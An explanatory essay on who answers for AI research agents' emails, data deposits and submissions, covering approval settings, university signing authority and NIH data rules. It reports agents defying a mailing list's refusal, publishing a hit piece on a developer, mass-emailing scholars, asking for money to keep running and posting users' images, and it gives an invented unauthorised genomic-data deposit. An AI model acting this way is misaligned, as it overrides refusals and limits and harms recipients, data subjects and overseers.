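# Who is responsible when an AI research agent sends an email, deposits data or submits a paper for a scholar

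## What a research agent can do in a scholar's name, and what it is to be responsible

An AI research agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a research goal over many steps and can act outside the conversation by sending email, moving files and filling in web forms. Scholars use these agents to search the literature, analyse data and write code, and some now also connect them to their mailboxes, data stores and journal accounts. An agent's emails, data deposits and paper submissions then reach other people under the scholar's name. If the agent does something nobody asked for, or does the right task badly, someone has to answer for it. Who that is depends on what it means to answer for something and on which rules one consults.

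Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, borrow IBM's definition of an agent as a system that performs tasks autonomously for a user by designing its own workflow and using whatever tools it has. By "autonomously" they mean only that it can act without outside supervision or control, as a self-driving car does. In their example, a scholar editing a volume of essays asks an agent to find ten researchers who have recently published on the topic, write each of them an invitation in the tone of her earlier emails, and offer meeting times from her calendar. The agent chooses the researchers and the wording. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, observe more generally that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to choose the means. Each invitation is a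 small commitment on the scholar's behalf, since anyone who accepts will expect a chapter in the book.

### How a connector works

A language model cannot reach a mailbox by itself, so a connector links the two. To set up the connector, the scholar picks a service such as Gmail in the AI product's settings, signs in to her own account, and reads and accepts a list of requested permissions. For Gmail, Google then issues a token, a kind of digital key, which the product can use until the token expires or the scholar or an administrator withdraws it.

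Google groups the permissions into fixed bundles called scopes. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope, which Google describes as covering reading, composing and sending. AWS's *Gmail integration* describes a narrower scope that only sends emails on the user's behalf. Neither scope distinguishes an email to a co-author from one to a journal editor or a stranger. After the scholar consents once, the agent can write to any of them as often as the product's settings allow. It can also act while she is away from her desk, since according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a new Gmail message can start a task, which pauses only if one of its actions requires approval.

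When a research agent sends an email for a scholar, the message leaves from her account. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* reports that in a hands-on test, the email appeared in the Sent folder like any other after the user clicked "Allow". The recipient sees the scholar's name and address, and the recipient's mail server logs a message from her. Unless the text mentions an agent, the recipient sees no obvious sign that one was involved.

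Where a journal or an archive offers no connector, an agent can go through the website. Keverenge's (2026) *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* reports that Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can fill in saved website logins if the user permits it. The site then logs the agent's actions under the scholar's account. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that another OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, cryptographically signs every web request so that sites can recognise it. But the same requests can also carry the label of an ordinary Chrome browser, and a site that does not check signatures may mistake the agent for a person. An agent's email may become easier to tell from the scholar's, as Keverenge also reports that Dots will soon have their own addresses, which a user can copy into a scheduling thread.

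### What current products ask before they act

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude could read and draft Gmail messages but not send them. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, reported that users still had to ask for a reply but could let Claude write and send it unseen. The feature was then limited to paid plans. The late-November version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes the connectors as available to all users. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, or shares a file in Google Drive. In a setting called Auto mode, Claude can do these things without asking, unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On Team and Enterprise plans, the plan's owners decide whether members may turn off confirmation,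 so a scholar whose university has such a plan may not have the choice.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. It includes sending an email among the actions that may need extra review because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The general menu does not include "allow all actions", but the setting may be available for individual apps. A university would normally license ChatGPT as a managed workspace, and OpenAI does not offer members of these workspaces "Always allow" as a lasting answer to an approval prompt.

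Dots go further in one respect, since OpenAI built them to find useful things to do before the user asks. At launch, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), research that a Dot started by itself used read-only tools, users could write Custom Rules to block an action or require approval for it, and some jobs, such as changing a password, stayed with the user. Enterprise administrators also had to switch Dots on at that time. By 2 December, Dots were on by default in Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

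Other companies require approval at different points. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that its agent, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* advises users to write one short, narrow rule for each action. One of its examples makes the bot ask before sending any external email, and another lets a routine command run automatically. Rules that a team's administrator requires always apply, and members cannot edit or delete them. These rules are part of Auto Review, a model-based feature that xAI cautions should not replace explicit approval boundaries.

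The person who chose the approval setting may also be someone other than the scholar. OpenAI sells workspace agents, which one member of an organisation can build for others to use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change something need a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this. A scholar may therefore use an agent whose operator, the person who set it running and gave it its tools, is a colleague.

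### Access and authority

All of these settings concern what an agent can do and when it stops to ask, not whether it has the authority to act. An agent has access when the software allows an action, such as sending an email with a valid token. It has authority when the people entitled to decide have agreed that it may act.

The providers' own documents are mostly about access. OpenAI explains that permission settings give an app no new access and change only when ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has. Anthropic says that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions", so nobody can use Claude to reach a file that she could not already open. This guards against snooping, and does not help a scholar who can open a file but has promised not to pass it on. If she holds interview transcripts under terms that forbid sharing, the connector lets the agent open them too, but the terms still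 bind her and neither she nor the agent has authority to move them. *Agentic AI in Research*, in the handbook of Harvard's Kempner Institute, tells researchers to send confidential data only to a service with an agreement that covers data of that level.

For financial trades, OpenAI distinguishes between allowing an app to act and authorising a particular action. Some ChatGPT plugins can place trades with a financial provider, and for these OpenAI writes that "a saved app permission is not standing permission to trade". The user must confirm each transaction separately. With email, the holder of a personal account may be able to allow all actions in advance. If she does, that is good evidence that she did not want to see prompts, but rather weak evidence that she agreed to any particular email. One could argue that she read the warning, made her choice and accepted whatever followed, but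 the setting covers every message the agent might compose, whether to her co-author or to the president of her university, and hardly anyone who turns it on has all of those in mind.

### Four questions in one

The word "responsible" causes trouble of its own. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, separate causal from moral responsibility with the case of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage. The parent, who had a duty to supervise and did not, is the one to blame. For an agent that acts in a scholar's name a finer division helps, because "who is responsible?" can mean any of these:

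1. Whose act was it? That is, to whom do the recipients and the rules attribute the email or the deposit?
2. Who must explain what happened, on what instructions and under what settings?
3. Who faces the sanction, or pays?
4. Who must repair the damage, for example by correcting the record or telling the people affected?

In an invented case, Professor Ruiz leads a study of sleep disorders and has a project mailbox in her name. Her postdoc, Tom, connects an agent to it, turns off confirmation and asks it to remind forty participants of their next visit. The agent puts all forty addresses in the "To" line, so every participant can see who else is in the study.

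The participants see the email as Ruiz's act because it came from her address and concerned her study. Tom has to explain what happened, since he wrote the instruction, chose the setting and can open the agent's activity record. Suppose that any fine from the data-protection regulator falls on the university, which is legally responsible for the participants' data. The study coordinator has to handle the repair, because the study's protocol assigns the coordinator to contact participants after a breach of privacy.

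Another university might answer the four questions differently, and in a one-person project the same person could be the answer to all of them. But no answer follows from any other. Ruiz can truthfully say that she never saw the email, which affects whether she deserves a reprimand but not whether somebody must ring forty people. Tom can truthfully say that the agent sent it, but he still has to explain the settings.

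### Why the agent answers for nothing, and the responsibility gap

The agent caused the email to be sent, but present rules place none of the four burdens on it. For moral responsibility, Resnik and colleagues require that one caused the act, had a duty in the matter and is a moral agent, able to understand a duty and be moved by it. In their view current AI systems fail the last condition, which is also why they oppose naming such systems as authors. They concede that some philosophers set the bar lower. Even by a lower standard, an agent has no money to pay a fine and no post to lose. It can produce an explanation on request, but Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, warn that a model's explanations do not reliably reflect how it arrived at an output. It can send a correction, but the duty to correct belongs to a person. Resnik and colleagues take seriously the possibility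 that law could one day give AI systems a legal status like that of corporations, but they argue that this would still not make the systems morally accountable. Present rules exclude agents more clearly than they establish who is responsible. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reported in June 2026 on a brief from the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, a computing society, which found that neither the White House's policy framework nor new guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies fully resolves accountability for agents.

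If an AI agent cannot answer for an error and the people around it have good excuses, no one bears full responsibility. Hosseini and colleagues call this a responsibility gap. The excuses they consider are that the people overseeing the agent had too little training, did not know its limits, or could not check results too complicated for a human to follow. They compare researchers who rely too heavily on agents to drivers who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance. They propose naming one member of the team as "AI guarantor", who takes responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Lotz and Wenzel argue that only people who are actually able to check can bear responsibility, so any guarantor would have to meet that condition.

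Eight months later Resnik and Hosseini, now writing with Pennock, took a stricter view. They argued that it is morally indefensible to say no one is responsible when an agent commits misconduct, so the humans who use the system must take responsibility. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the four questions are kept separate. Being unable to check an agent's work is an excuse against blame, which is the third question, but it does not excuse anyone from explaining what the agent was set up to do or from putting things right. The excuse is also weaker for emails and deposits than for the research findings that Hosseini and colleagues mainly discuss. A scholar may be unable to follow a long machine-made analysis, but she can read a four-line email before it is sent. If nobody read it, that is usually because somebody chose a setting that let the agent send email without review, though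 the company that built the product may also share the blame.

### Three models of responsibility

Long before AI agents existed, people had to decide who is responsible when one party acts for another. Three of the arrangements they came up with are relevant to a scholar's agent.

The law of agency governs cases in which one person, the principal, has someone else act for her, as a client does with a broker. The principal is responsible for acts she allowed, and sometimes for acts that outsiders could reasonably believe she had allowed.

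The principal investigator, who leads a research project, answers to the university, the funder and the journal for its conduct, including work that students and staff did without her. By analogy, she would be responsible for an agent's acts because she runs the project, regardless of what she told it to do or not do.

Universities reserve some decisions, such as signing a contract or a data agreement, for named office-holders, and their rules determine who may delegate that power. When an agent makes such a decision for a scholar, the test is whether she had the power to make it herself.

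## Agents that write to scholars while their owners are not watching

When an agent sends an email from a scholar's own account, the recipient knows whom to ask about it. In 2026 scholars also began to get emails from agents with their own accounts. Many of these emails said that the sender was an AI system but did not say who had started it. When recipients did find the people who had started the agents, some of those people said they had not known what their agents were doing.

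### Velvet Vale

Air-L is a mailing list that the Association of Internet Researchers, a scholarly society, has run for more than twenty years. Any of its roughly 7,500 subscribers can send a message to all the others. Joining is free, but subscribers must use their real names, and the moderators can ask for a CV.

On 15 October 2026 a new subscriber, Velvet Vale (2026), wrote in *Introduction* that it was "an AI identity, not a living human being" and had been reading the list for several weeks. It proposed to explore with researchers whether an openly identified AI could take part in an intellectual community. It acknowledged the real-name rule, said it had told the list owner what it was when it asked about membership, and offered to stop posting if members did not want it there.

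The post did not mention that the moderators had already turned the agent down. They revealed this when they removed its account later that day, according to 凤凰网's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026; roughly, "AI slips into academia, and people's first reaction is to call its parents"). It is unclear how the agent managed to subscribe after the moderators refused it.

Ten minutes after the post, Julian Hopkins, a learning technologist at the University of Glasgow, replied that the agent's creator should introduce it and explain the research he supposed was behind it, so that people could make an informed choice about taking part. Alex Hanna wrote that she did not consent to an AI agent "ingesting" the list's messages. Another member searched online for the creator, found nobody and left the list.

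Someone then wrote to Velvet Vale to ask who ran it, and the reply named Kevin Quinn. On 17 October Quinn himself emailed some members and offered to answer questions. The association asked him to stop writing to members without permission. He later told an interviewer that he lived in Oklahoma, had no academic background and had created Velvet Vale for companionship. He said he knew little about its emails and had not directly told it to defy the moderators. He did not feel guilty, because he thought an AI that meant harm would not have announced what it was.

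On 19 October the association's president replied that whoever creates and runs an agent is responsible for what it does, even if nobody instructed it to do it. Some members had begun to wonder whether the affair was a stunt to sell clothes, so in the same email she also explained two new T-shirts in the association's shop, one reading "I do not consent" and the other showing Velvet Vale's gravestone.

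Quinn has a better case than his remark about harmful intentions suggests. A man who makes an agent for companionship has no particular reason to expect it to apply to a scholarly mailing list, get a refusal and subscribe anyway. Accepting a refusal is a basic expectation of such a system, so part of the fault may lie with whoever trained the underlying model. The damage was also small. The agent posted one introduction, admitted to being an AI and gave its creator's name when a member asked, and Quinn came forward within two days.

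The best argument for the president's view is that only Quinn could have prevented the incident. He could decide whether the agent had a mailbox, look at what it sent and switch it off. The subscribers could do none of these things, and their moderators had already done what they could by saying no. Accepting "I never told it to" as a full answer would also give operators a reason not to check their agents' mail, because those who never looked would be better placed than those who checked every evening.

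### Three other senders

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, received an email, "A note from an unusual reader", about a paper he had just published on whether AI models can tell if they are conscious. In the second paragraph the sender identified itself as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traces the email to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student of physics and computer science, who had built the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it a lasting memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do. It turned to philosophy papers, then wrote to Shevlin and to one researcher each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shevlin replied, but the agent could not read his message, perhaps because of an error. Yue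 took most of a month to come forward.

Although Yue had not asked for the emails, he had asked for whatever the agent came up with, so surprise is a weaker excuse for him than for Quinn. But he also has much less to excuse, since the emails were polite and there were only three.

The agent ColonistOne describes itself as the chief marketing officer of The Colony, a network for AI agents. By its own count, which 凤凰网 relays, it wrote to 2,142 addresses between 1 June and 22 September 2026, or about nineteen a day, and 1,036 of them were academic. The magazine *Science* covered its requests for help on 2 October. Its original task was to find people interested in a project on how agents use English with one another. Later it began asking researchers whether anyone had already studied technical problems it had run into. Scholars normally answer such questions themselves by searching the literature.

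iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026), a Russian blog post, describes an email that Achaz von Hardenberg, an ecologist at the University of Pavia, received in August. The sender asked whether his formulas for counting wild animals could also help find hidden faults in computer code.

The third group of emails came from iLands, a platform where users create agents that provide services to other users, free or for a fee. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and ethics at New York University, received more than fifty emails from iLands agents in one week of September. They tended to mention his work, ask a scholarly question, and then request a donation or offer services. Agents elsewhere have asked for money more directly. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, summarising a *New York Times* report, describes one that asked the Oxford researcher Toby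 Ord to help pay for its continued existence, on the grounds that he had thought carefully about the economics of AI welfare.

### Disclosing who runs an agent

Velvet Vale, Yue's agent and ColonistOne all disclosed that they were AI systems. That helps the recipient interpret the message, but it does not identify who can explain it, correct it or stop the agent. Velvet Vale's post also assured members that it remained subject to "human oversight". Readers would take this to mean that a person was following along, but by Quinn's own account he mostly was not. In its introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, ColonistOne promises to adjust if the community finds its participation inappropriate, but it names no human who would make sure it does.

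The usual ways of holding someone to account are hard to apply when an agent's operator is unknown. Under the law of agency, for example, an act can bind a principal if she led outsiders to believe that she had allowed it, a rule known as apparent authority. Here the outsiders do not know who the principal is. An agent's promises are also harder to rely on. An iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for material he had collected on suspected fake papers, and promised not to share it. Barnett did not respond, because the material was sensitive and he could not tell where it would end up. CI-Work, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, supports his caution. It tested nine models on 125 simulated workplace tasks that required them to use internal documents without passing on the sensitive parts.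 Depending on the model, they leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent responded by publishing an article that attacked his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). In a later post on the same blog, he argues that reputation keeps people honest only because others know whom to punish or ignore. An agent that anyone can edit, copy or discard has no reputation to lose, so he thinks there must be a way to trace it to the operator responsible.

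Some operators deliberately keep their names out of their agents' emails. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* describes one of the agents that wrote to the security expert Schneier. The agent had a digital wallet holding $4.75, 24 hours to turn that into $10, and a rule against borrowing its operator's identity. The rule sensibly keeps the agent from signing things in the operator's name, but it also leaves the recipient with no one to complain to.

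One reason to let operators stay anonymous is that a hobbyist who puts his name on every message his agent sends may attract far more abuse than a misdirected email deserves. Most recipients only want the emails to stop or their data deleted, and a contact address that a person reads would be enough for that. The platform could hold the operator's name in case of serious harm. Moderators of a list with a real-name rule could reasonably ask for the name, as they do of everybody else.

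### What the emails cost

An agent can write a personal-looking email with almost no effort, but a scholar needs a minute or two to read it and work out what it is. If each of ColonistOne's 1,036 academic recipients spent two minutes on one message, they would spend about 35 hours in total. The agent reported exchanges with 45 scholars, some of whom had written first, so fewer than one in twenty of the academic addresses led to a conversation.

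Academics are attractive targets partly because their universities filter less. *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, written by the agent ColonistOne and posted under the account name Colin Easton, describes how the agent emailed a story tip to a technology newsletter. A bot there classed the email as AI-written and blocked the agent's whole domain, which ColonistOne had set up because Gmail was rejecting mail from its previous one. ColonistOne called off several further pitches, then ranked the places where unsolicited email still works. It put academic addresses first because most universities filter spam but do not check whether an AI wrote a message.

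Universities could install such checks, but these might also block a doctoral student's email to a professor because she polished it with ChatGPT. An email that engages closely with a scholar's recent paper also used to show that somebody had taken the trouble to read it, but after fifty such emails from iLands, scholars can't reasonably assume that. Shevlin expects a flood of personalised messages and thinks he may need his own agent to filter them.

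Not everyone minds these emails. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a message from an agent called Elif that had found his blog posts, connected them to a product idea and disclosed that it was an agent. He asked whether the exchange had respected his time and given him useful information, and decided that it had. That is a fair test of a single email, and Shevlin's might pass it too. It is less useful for judging a campaign, because recipients can apply it only after reading the emails, when the bad ones have already wasted their time. *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), from the writer Dan Hon's newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, treats agents that solicit freelancers and journalists as a kind of spam. That comparison seems right for bulk senders, whether they send me-too emails or scholarly questions.

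### Subjects of an experiment

The member who left Air-L did not want to be an experimental subject without knowing it. Internet researchers are quick to raise this objection, since they often study what people write online. It is unclear whether a research-ethics board would have had any say.

In the United States, the federal Common Rule covers human-subjects research that the government funds or conducts, and many universities hold their other research to similar standards. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom the researcher gathers and analyses information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Quinn belonged to no research institution. He wanted company and, as far as anyone knows, was not studying the list, so no ethics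 board would have had jurisdiction over him.

Suppose instead that a university researcher had run Velvet Vale to find out how scholars react to an AI member. The introduction would have been an interaction with human subjects and the replies would have been data, so she would have had to apply to the review board before the first message was sent. Boards can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise. A board seems unlikely to do so after the moderators had refused the agent entry.

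Yue's project is harder to classify. He was at a university and called it an experiment, but he was studying what the model did when it was free to act, and the rules cover research that gathers information about people. His project probably fell outside them, though it would probably have been covered if he had collected and analysed the recipients' answers. To Shevlin the two projects would have looked the same, since in both cases a stranger's software took up some of his time.

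Hanna's objection holds even if there was no experiment. She did not want an agent to take in the list's messages, and the member who left feared that someone would keep her emails for other uses. Air-L's discussions appear in a web archive, which weakens any claim that they are private, but people who post to the list are still writing for colleagues. Members needed Quinn to tell them what the agent had stored and to delete it if they asked, which an ethics board could not have done for them.

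### Is failing to watch the fault?

Ignorance excuses someone only if he is not to blame for being ignorant. A driver who hits a cyclist may have an excuse if he could not have seen her, but not if he failed to see her because he was reading his messages.

An operator's responsibility depends on what he could have foreseen and how much trouble it would have been to prevent. Quinn only needed to realise that an agent able to send email might send some to people who did not want it, even if he probably could not have predicted that his agent would get round a refusal from a scholarly society. Approving the first message to any new address, or looking through the mailbox once a week, would have taken little effort. The moderators' refusal presumably went to the agent's address, and Velvet Vale then read the list for several weeks before it posted. A weekly check would probably have shown Quinn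 both the refusal and the list messages that kept arriving despite it.

The operator's fault was letting the agent write to strangers without ever checking, not making the agent. How serious that fault is depends on how many strangers the agent can reach. If the operator had required approval for every message and the software had ignored the setting, the operator would have a much better excuse and the provider a worse one.

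Giving an agent harmless instructions is not enough of a precaution, as the MJ Rathbun case showed. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator said he had neither ordered nor read the attack on Shambaugh. He called the project a "social experiment" and apologised. The Shamblog quotes another writer who called the agent's configuration "very tame" and said the agent caused real harm anyway. The tame configuration may have helped the operator's case in February, when few people had seen an agent behave this way. As more such cases become known, harmless instructions become a weaker defence.

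A stricter rule would hold operators responsible regardless of fault, as many places do with dog owners, who must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. One reason for such a rule is that recipients cannot see an agent's instructions, settings or logs. Quinn may well be telling the truth about what he told Velvet Vale, but the members of Air-L have only his word for it. If recipients had to prove carelessness, most careless operators would avoid responsibility. But a strict rule would also punish careful people. It might have deterred Yue, whose small experiment did little harm and taught people something about how agents behave.

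A strict rule is easier to accept if it covers only explanation and repair. Someone with a good excuse may not be to blame but still owes both, as with Ruiz and Tom. A careful operator can come forward, explain the set-up, stop the emails and delete what the agent collected with little effort, and nobody else is in a position to do so. By that standard, the month in which Shevlin did not know whom to ask is harder to defend than the email he received. Blame and penalties can still depend on how careless the operator was.

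The president was therefore right that Quinn had to answer for Velvet Vale, even if Quinn deserves only mild blame. A scholar who did the same would deserve more blame, because she would know why a mailing list has a real-name rule. She might also be subject to research-misconduct rules under which recklessness can be enough for a finding against her.

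## An agent that deposits restricted data, and who in a university may authorise it

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents used in its own research had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. The agents had access to the files because OpenAI trains its models partly on what people put into ChatGPT. The company had not known about the uploads, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), an AFP report in Geo News.

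The links were unlisted, but people could still have found the images, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The hosting companies removed most of them, but some were still online when the news broke. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether any showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, 2026).

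AFP described the users as having authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, says more precisely that they had not opted out. Either way, they had agreed at most to training, not to having their images posted on a public website.

OpenAI strips names, contact details and metadata from what users have posted before training on it, so it cannot trace the 53 images to the people who supplied them. This protects a user if a stranger finds her picture, but it also means OpenAI cannot tell her what happened to it.

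These agents worked for an AI company, not a scholar. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told Mills that something similar could plausibly happen to an organisation whose staff give an agent an instruction and access to sensitive information. University laboratories fit that description rather well. Many hold data under contracts that forbid sharing, yet many journals press authors to share data.

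### An invented deposit

In another invented case, Professor Ruiz, the sleep researcher from the earlier example, studies the genetics of narcolepsy. She has no large sample of her own, so she uses one from dbGaP, a genetic archive that belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. The files contain the genomes and sleep histories of 4,000 people, without their names. They are controlled-access data, so researchers must apply for them, and an NIH committee decides whether each project fits the limits on their use.

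Tom, her postdoc, is finishing the paper. On Friday afternoon he asks an agent to get the manuscript ready and make sure it meets the journal's requirements. He lets it use the lab's account at a public data repository. The account is in Ruiz's name, and she gave him the password years ago.

The agent reads in the journal's guidelines that authors must make their data openly available. It finds the folder with the dbGaP files, creates a record in the repository with Ruiz as the depositor, uploads everything and presses "publish" at ten past six. Then it pastes the link into the manuscript. When Ruiz reads the draft at nine on Monday morning and clicks the link, the page shows 31 downloads.

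The deposit was unnecessary. Journals with open-data rules commonly exempt data that authors are not free to share, and a sentence explaining how to apply to NIH for the data would probably have been enough.

### Who can sign for a university

A university can act only through people, so it needs rules about whose signature commits it. Typically the governing board holds the power to make contracts and delegates parts of it in writing, first to the president, then to a vice-president for research, then to a few people in the grants office. Each delegation sets limits, for example on the kind of contract or the amount of money. The person who receives the power generally may not pass it on unless the delegation allows it.

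Most professors are not part of this chain. Ruiz can choose her research question, her journal and, within limits, her staff, but she has no authority to sign a data agreement on the university's behalf.

NIH calls the person who can make such promises the signing official. UTHealth Houston's *eRA Commons*, a guide to the website where universities manage their NIH grants, says this person has authority "to legally bind the institution in grant-administration matters". At the University of Colorado Boulder, the office of contracts and grants reviews and signs the agreement for genomic data, according to the university's *New Data Management and Access Requirements for NIH Genomic Data* (2025).

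The agreement for dbGaP data is called the Data Use Certification (DUC). NIH's standard version, the *Universal DUC*, is between the principal investigator, her university, represented by its signing official, and NIH. The university certifies that the investigator is in good standing and eligible to do independent research, so postdocs, students and trainees cannot apply. Tom could not have applied for the narcolepsy data himself. He may work with them only because the agreement also covers staff and trainees under Ruiz's direct supervision.

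Other data contracts have a similar structure. Salisbury University's *data transfer agreement* limits access to "Authorized Persons", who must have obligations consistent with the agreement and must either need the data for the project or provide a service connected with the data. The receiving university needs the provider's prior written consent to release the data to anyone else.

A signing official therefore vouches for particular people. The ABCD Study, a large American study of adolescent brain development, requires the official to attest to the status of every recipient on the request (ABCD Study, *NIST attestation language*, 2026). The official does not vouch for any software those people may later connect to their files.

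### Whose account it is

An official shows her authority by signing a paper document or by logging in to an online system, so the rules about accounts matter almost as much as the rules about signatures.

UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-139 Unauthorized Use of Credentials is Prohibited* summarises the rules for eRA Commons, NIH's grants website. Each user must have a personal passphrase, never share it, and not let unauthorised users access anything with their credentials. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. NIH singles out signing officials because they have legal authority over grants.

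Case Western Reserve University's *For federal systems, each CWRU user must have their own account* tells staff that they need separate accounts because, when someone attests that a submission is truthful and complete, the system is "recording that YOU are the person with the knowledge and authority" to do so. If three people share an account, that record may be false, and nobody can tell from it who attested.

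University of Akron's *More Thoughts on Cyber Safety and NIH-Funded Research* relays a message from NIH that eRA users can delegate access instead of sharing passwords, except for peer review. NIH's *manage delegation* describes how a user can give certain powers to another Commons user and take them back later. An assistant given these powers logs in under her own name, and the record shows both who acted and who authorised her.

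An agent that works in a browser where a scholar has already logged in defeats the purpose of the ban on sharing, even though it may comply with the wording. The scholar never typed her password into a chat, and a program is arguably not a "user". But if the agent ticks a box to affirm that an application is accurate, the system records that a person affirmed it when no person did. The scholar can avoid this problem by having the agent only fill in the form, then reading the statement and ticking the box herself.

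The public repository in Ruiz's case is not a federal system, so NIH's rules on passphrases do not apply to it. She probably broke the repository's terms or her university's computing policy by sharing the password with Tom, as many heads of laboratories do. The deposit still looks like hers, and only Tom's records show that it was not.

### Whether software can be a delegate

Clinical trials have an especially careful system for recording who may do what. The international guideline on good clinical practice, which regulators and the drug industry revised in 2025 as ICH E6(R3), allows the investigator who runs a trial site to delegate tasks to other "persons or parties". The investigator remains responsible for what they do, and must make sure they are qualified, oversee their work and keep a record of anyone given significant tasks.

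The record is usually a table with a row for each person, listing their tasks, start and stop dates, and signature. An inspector should be able to find out in a minute whether the nurse who obtained a patient's consent on 3 March was authorised to do so that day.

The guideline deals with computer systems separately. Those who run a trial must check that a system works as intended and control who can use it, much as they would with laboratory equipment. An agent that schedules visits would therefore be documented with the trial's systems, and the coordinator who uses it would be listed in the delegation record.

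The other arrangements do not fit software any better. An eRA user can delegate to another Commons user, who must have her own passphrase and answer for what she attests. NIH's data agreement covers people who work under the investigator or are named on the request. Salisbury's wording is the broadest. A company providing a service connected with the data could count as an authorised person if its contract contained consistent obligations, but the authorisation would apply to the company and not to its software.

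Adding an agent to an investigator's delegation record would achieve little. Each entry shows that somebody with the right training accepted a task, could have refused it, and can be questioned about it afterwards. An agent's entry would show only that the investigator had switched on a program, which she can record more honestly under her own name.

### Which rule the deposit broke

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers that they may not share controlled-access data with any person or entity outside their access request without NIH's written approval. Publishing the files in an open repository shares them with everyone, including people outside that request.

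There may also have been an earlier breach. The same notice treats sharing controlled-access data with public generative AI tools, through prompts or other interfaces, as a violation in itself. If Tom's agent was an ordinary commercial product that read the files on its provider's servers, the breach began when it opened them. If the agent ran entirely on a secure university machine, opening the files was probably allowed and the upload was the only violation.

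A product that the university has licensed under its own contract falls somewhere between the two. NIH gives "third party tools" as an example of public ones, a phrase that could cover nearly every agent on the market or only those without a suitable contract. Approved users must also attest that the systems they use for the data, including outside cloud services, meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Tom could have asked the office that signed the agreement, since its job includes answering such questions, though it might have had to ask NIH.

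The notice also covers generative AI models that approved users develop with controlled-access data. NIH counts such a model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. The users may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. If Ruiz's team had trained such a model for the paper, an agent that withheld the genomes but published the model would still have broken the agreement.

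The agreement binds Ruiz, Tom and the university, so they are responsible for the breach. Neither the agent nor its supplier is a party. Under an earlier version of NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* (2019), researchers could lose access to the data after a breach. This can be worse than a fine for a laboratory that depends on other people's samples. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management* advises the university's researchers that NIH expects timely reporting and cooperation after an incident.

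### Who could have said yes

Even if the agent had asked Ruiz before publishing the files and she had said yes, the deposit would still have been unauthorised. Neither she nor the signing official had the authority to approve it. Only NIH could have allowed it, in writing, and NIH itself expects users to respect the limits set by the institutions that collected the data.

With other data the answer changes, sometimes a great deal:

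| What the laboratory wants to deposit | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Its own unrestricted data, such as measurements from mice | Usually the principal investigator |
| Its own participants' genomes, in an NIH controlled-access archive | The investigator and the signing official together |
| Its own participants' genomes, in an open repository | The university, if the participants' consent allows it |
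| Genomes it obtained from dbGaP | NIH, in writing |

For unrestricted data, NIH has let investigators change the repository in an approved data-sharing plan without asking first since 1 October 2026, according to its *Implementation Update*. They need only report the change in their progress report. An agent that read this rule might well conclude that investigators may always choose the repository.

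The form in OMB.report's *Data Submission Certification*, for depositing participants' genomes in a controlled archive, has signature lines for the investigator and the signing official. It is also used to record the limits that participants' consent places on each group of data, such as use in genetic studies only.

The rules on open release of such data are the least settled. In December 2025, NIH asked for comments on a draft policy for all controlled-access data from human participants (NIH, 2025). According to the CITI Program, which provides training in research ethics, the draft would let a laboratory share genomic data openly only if the participants' consent allowed it and the institution, not just the investigator, judged the risk to be very low, or if the law required it.

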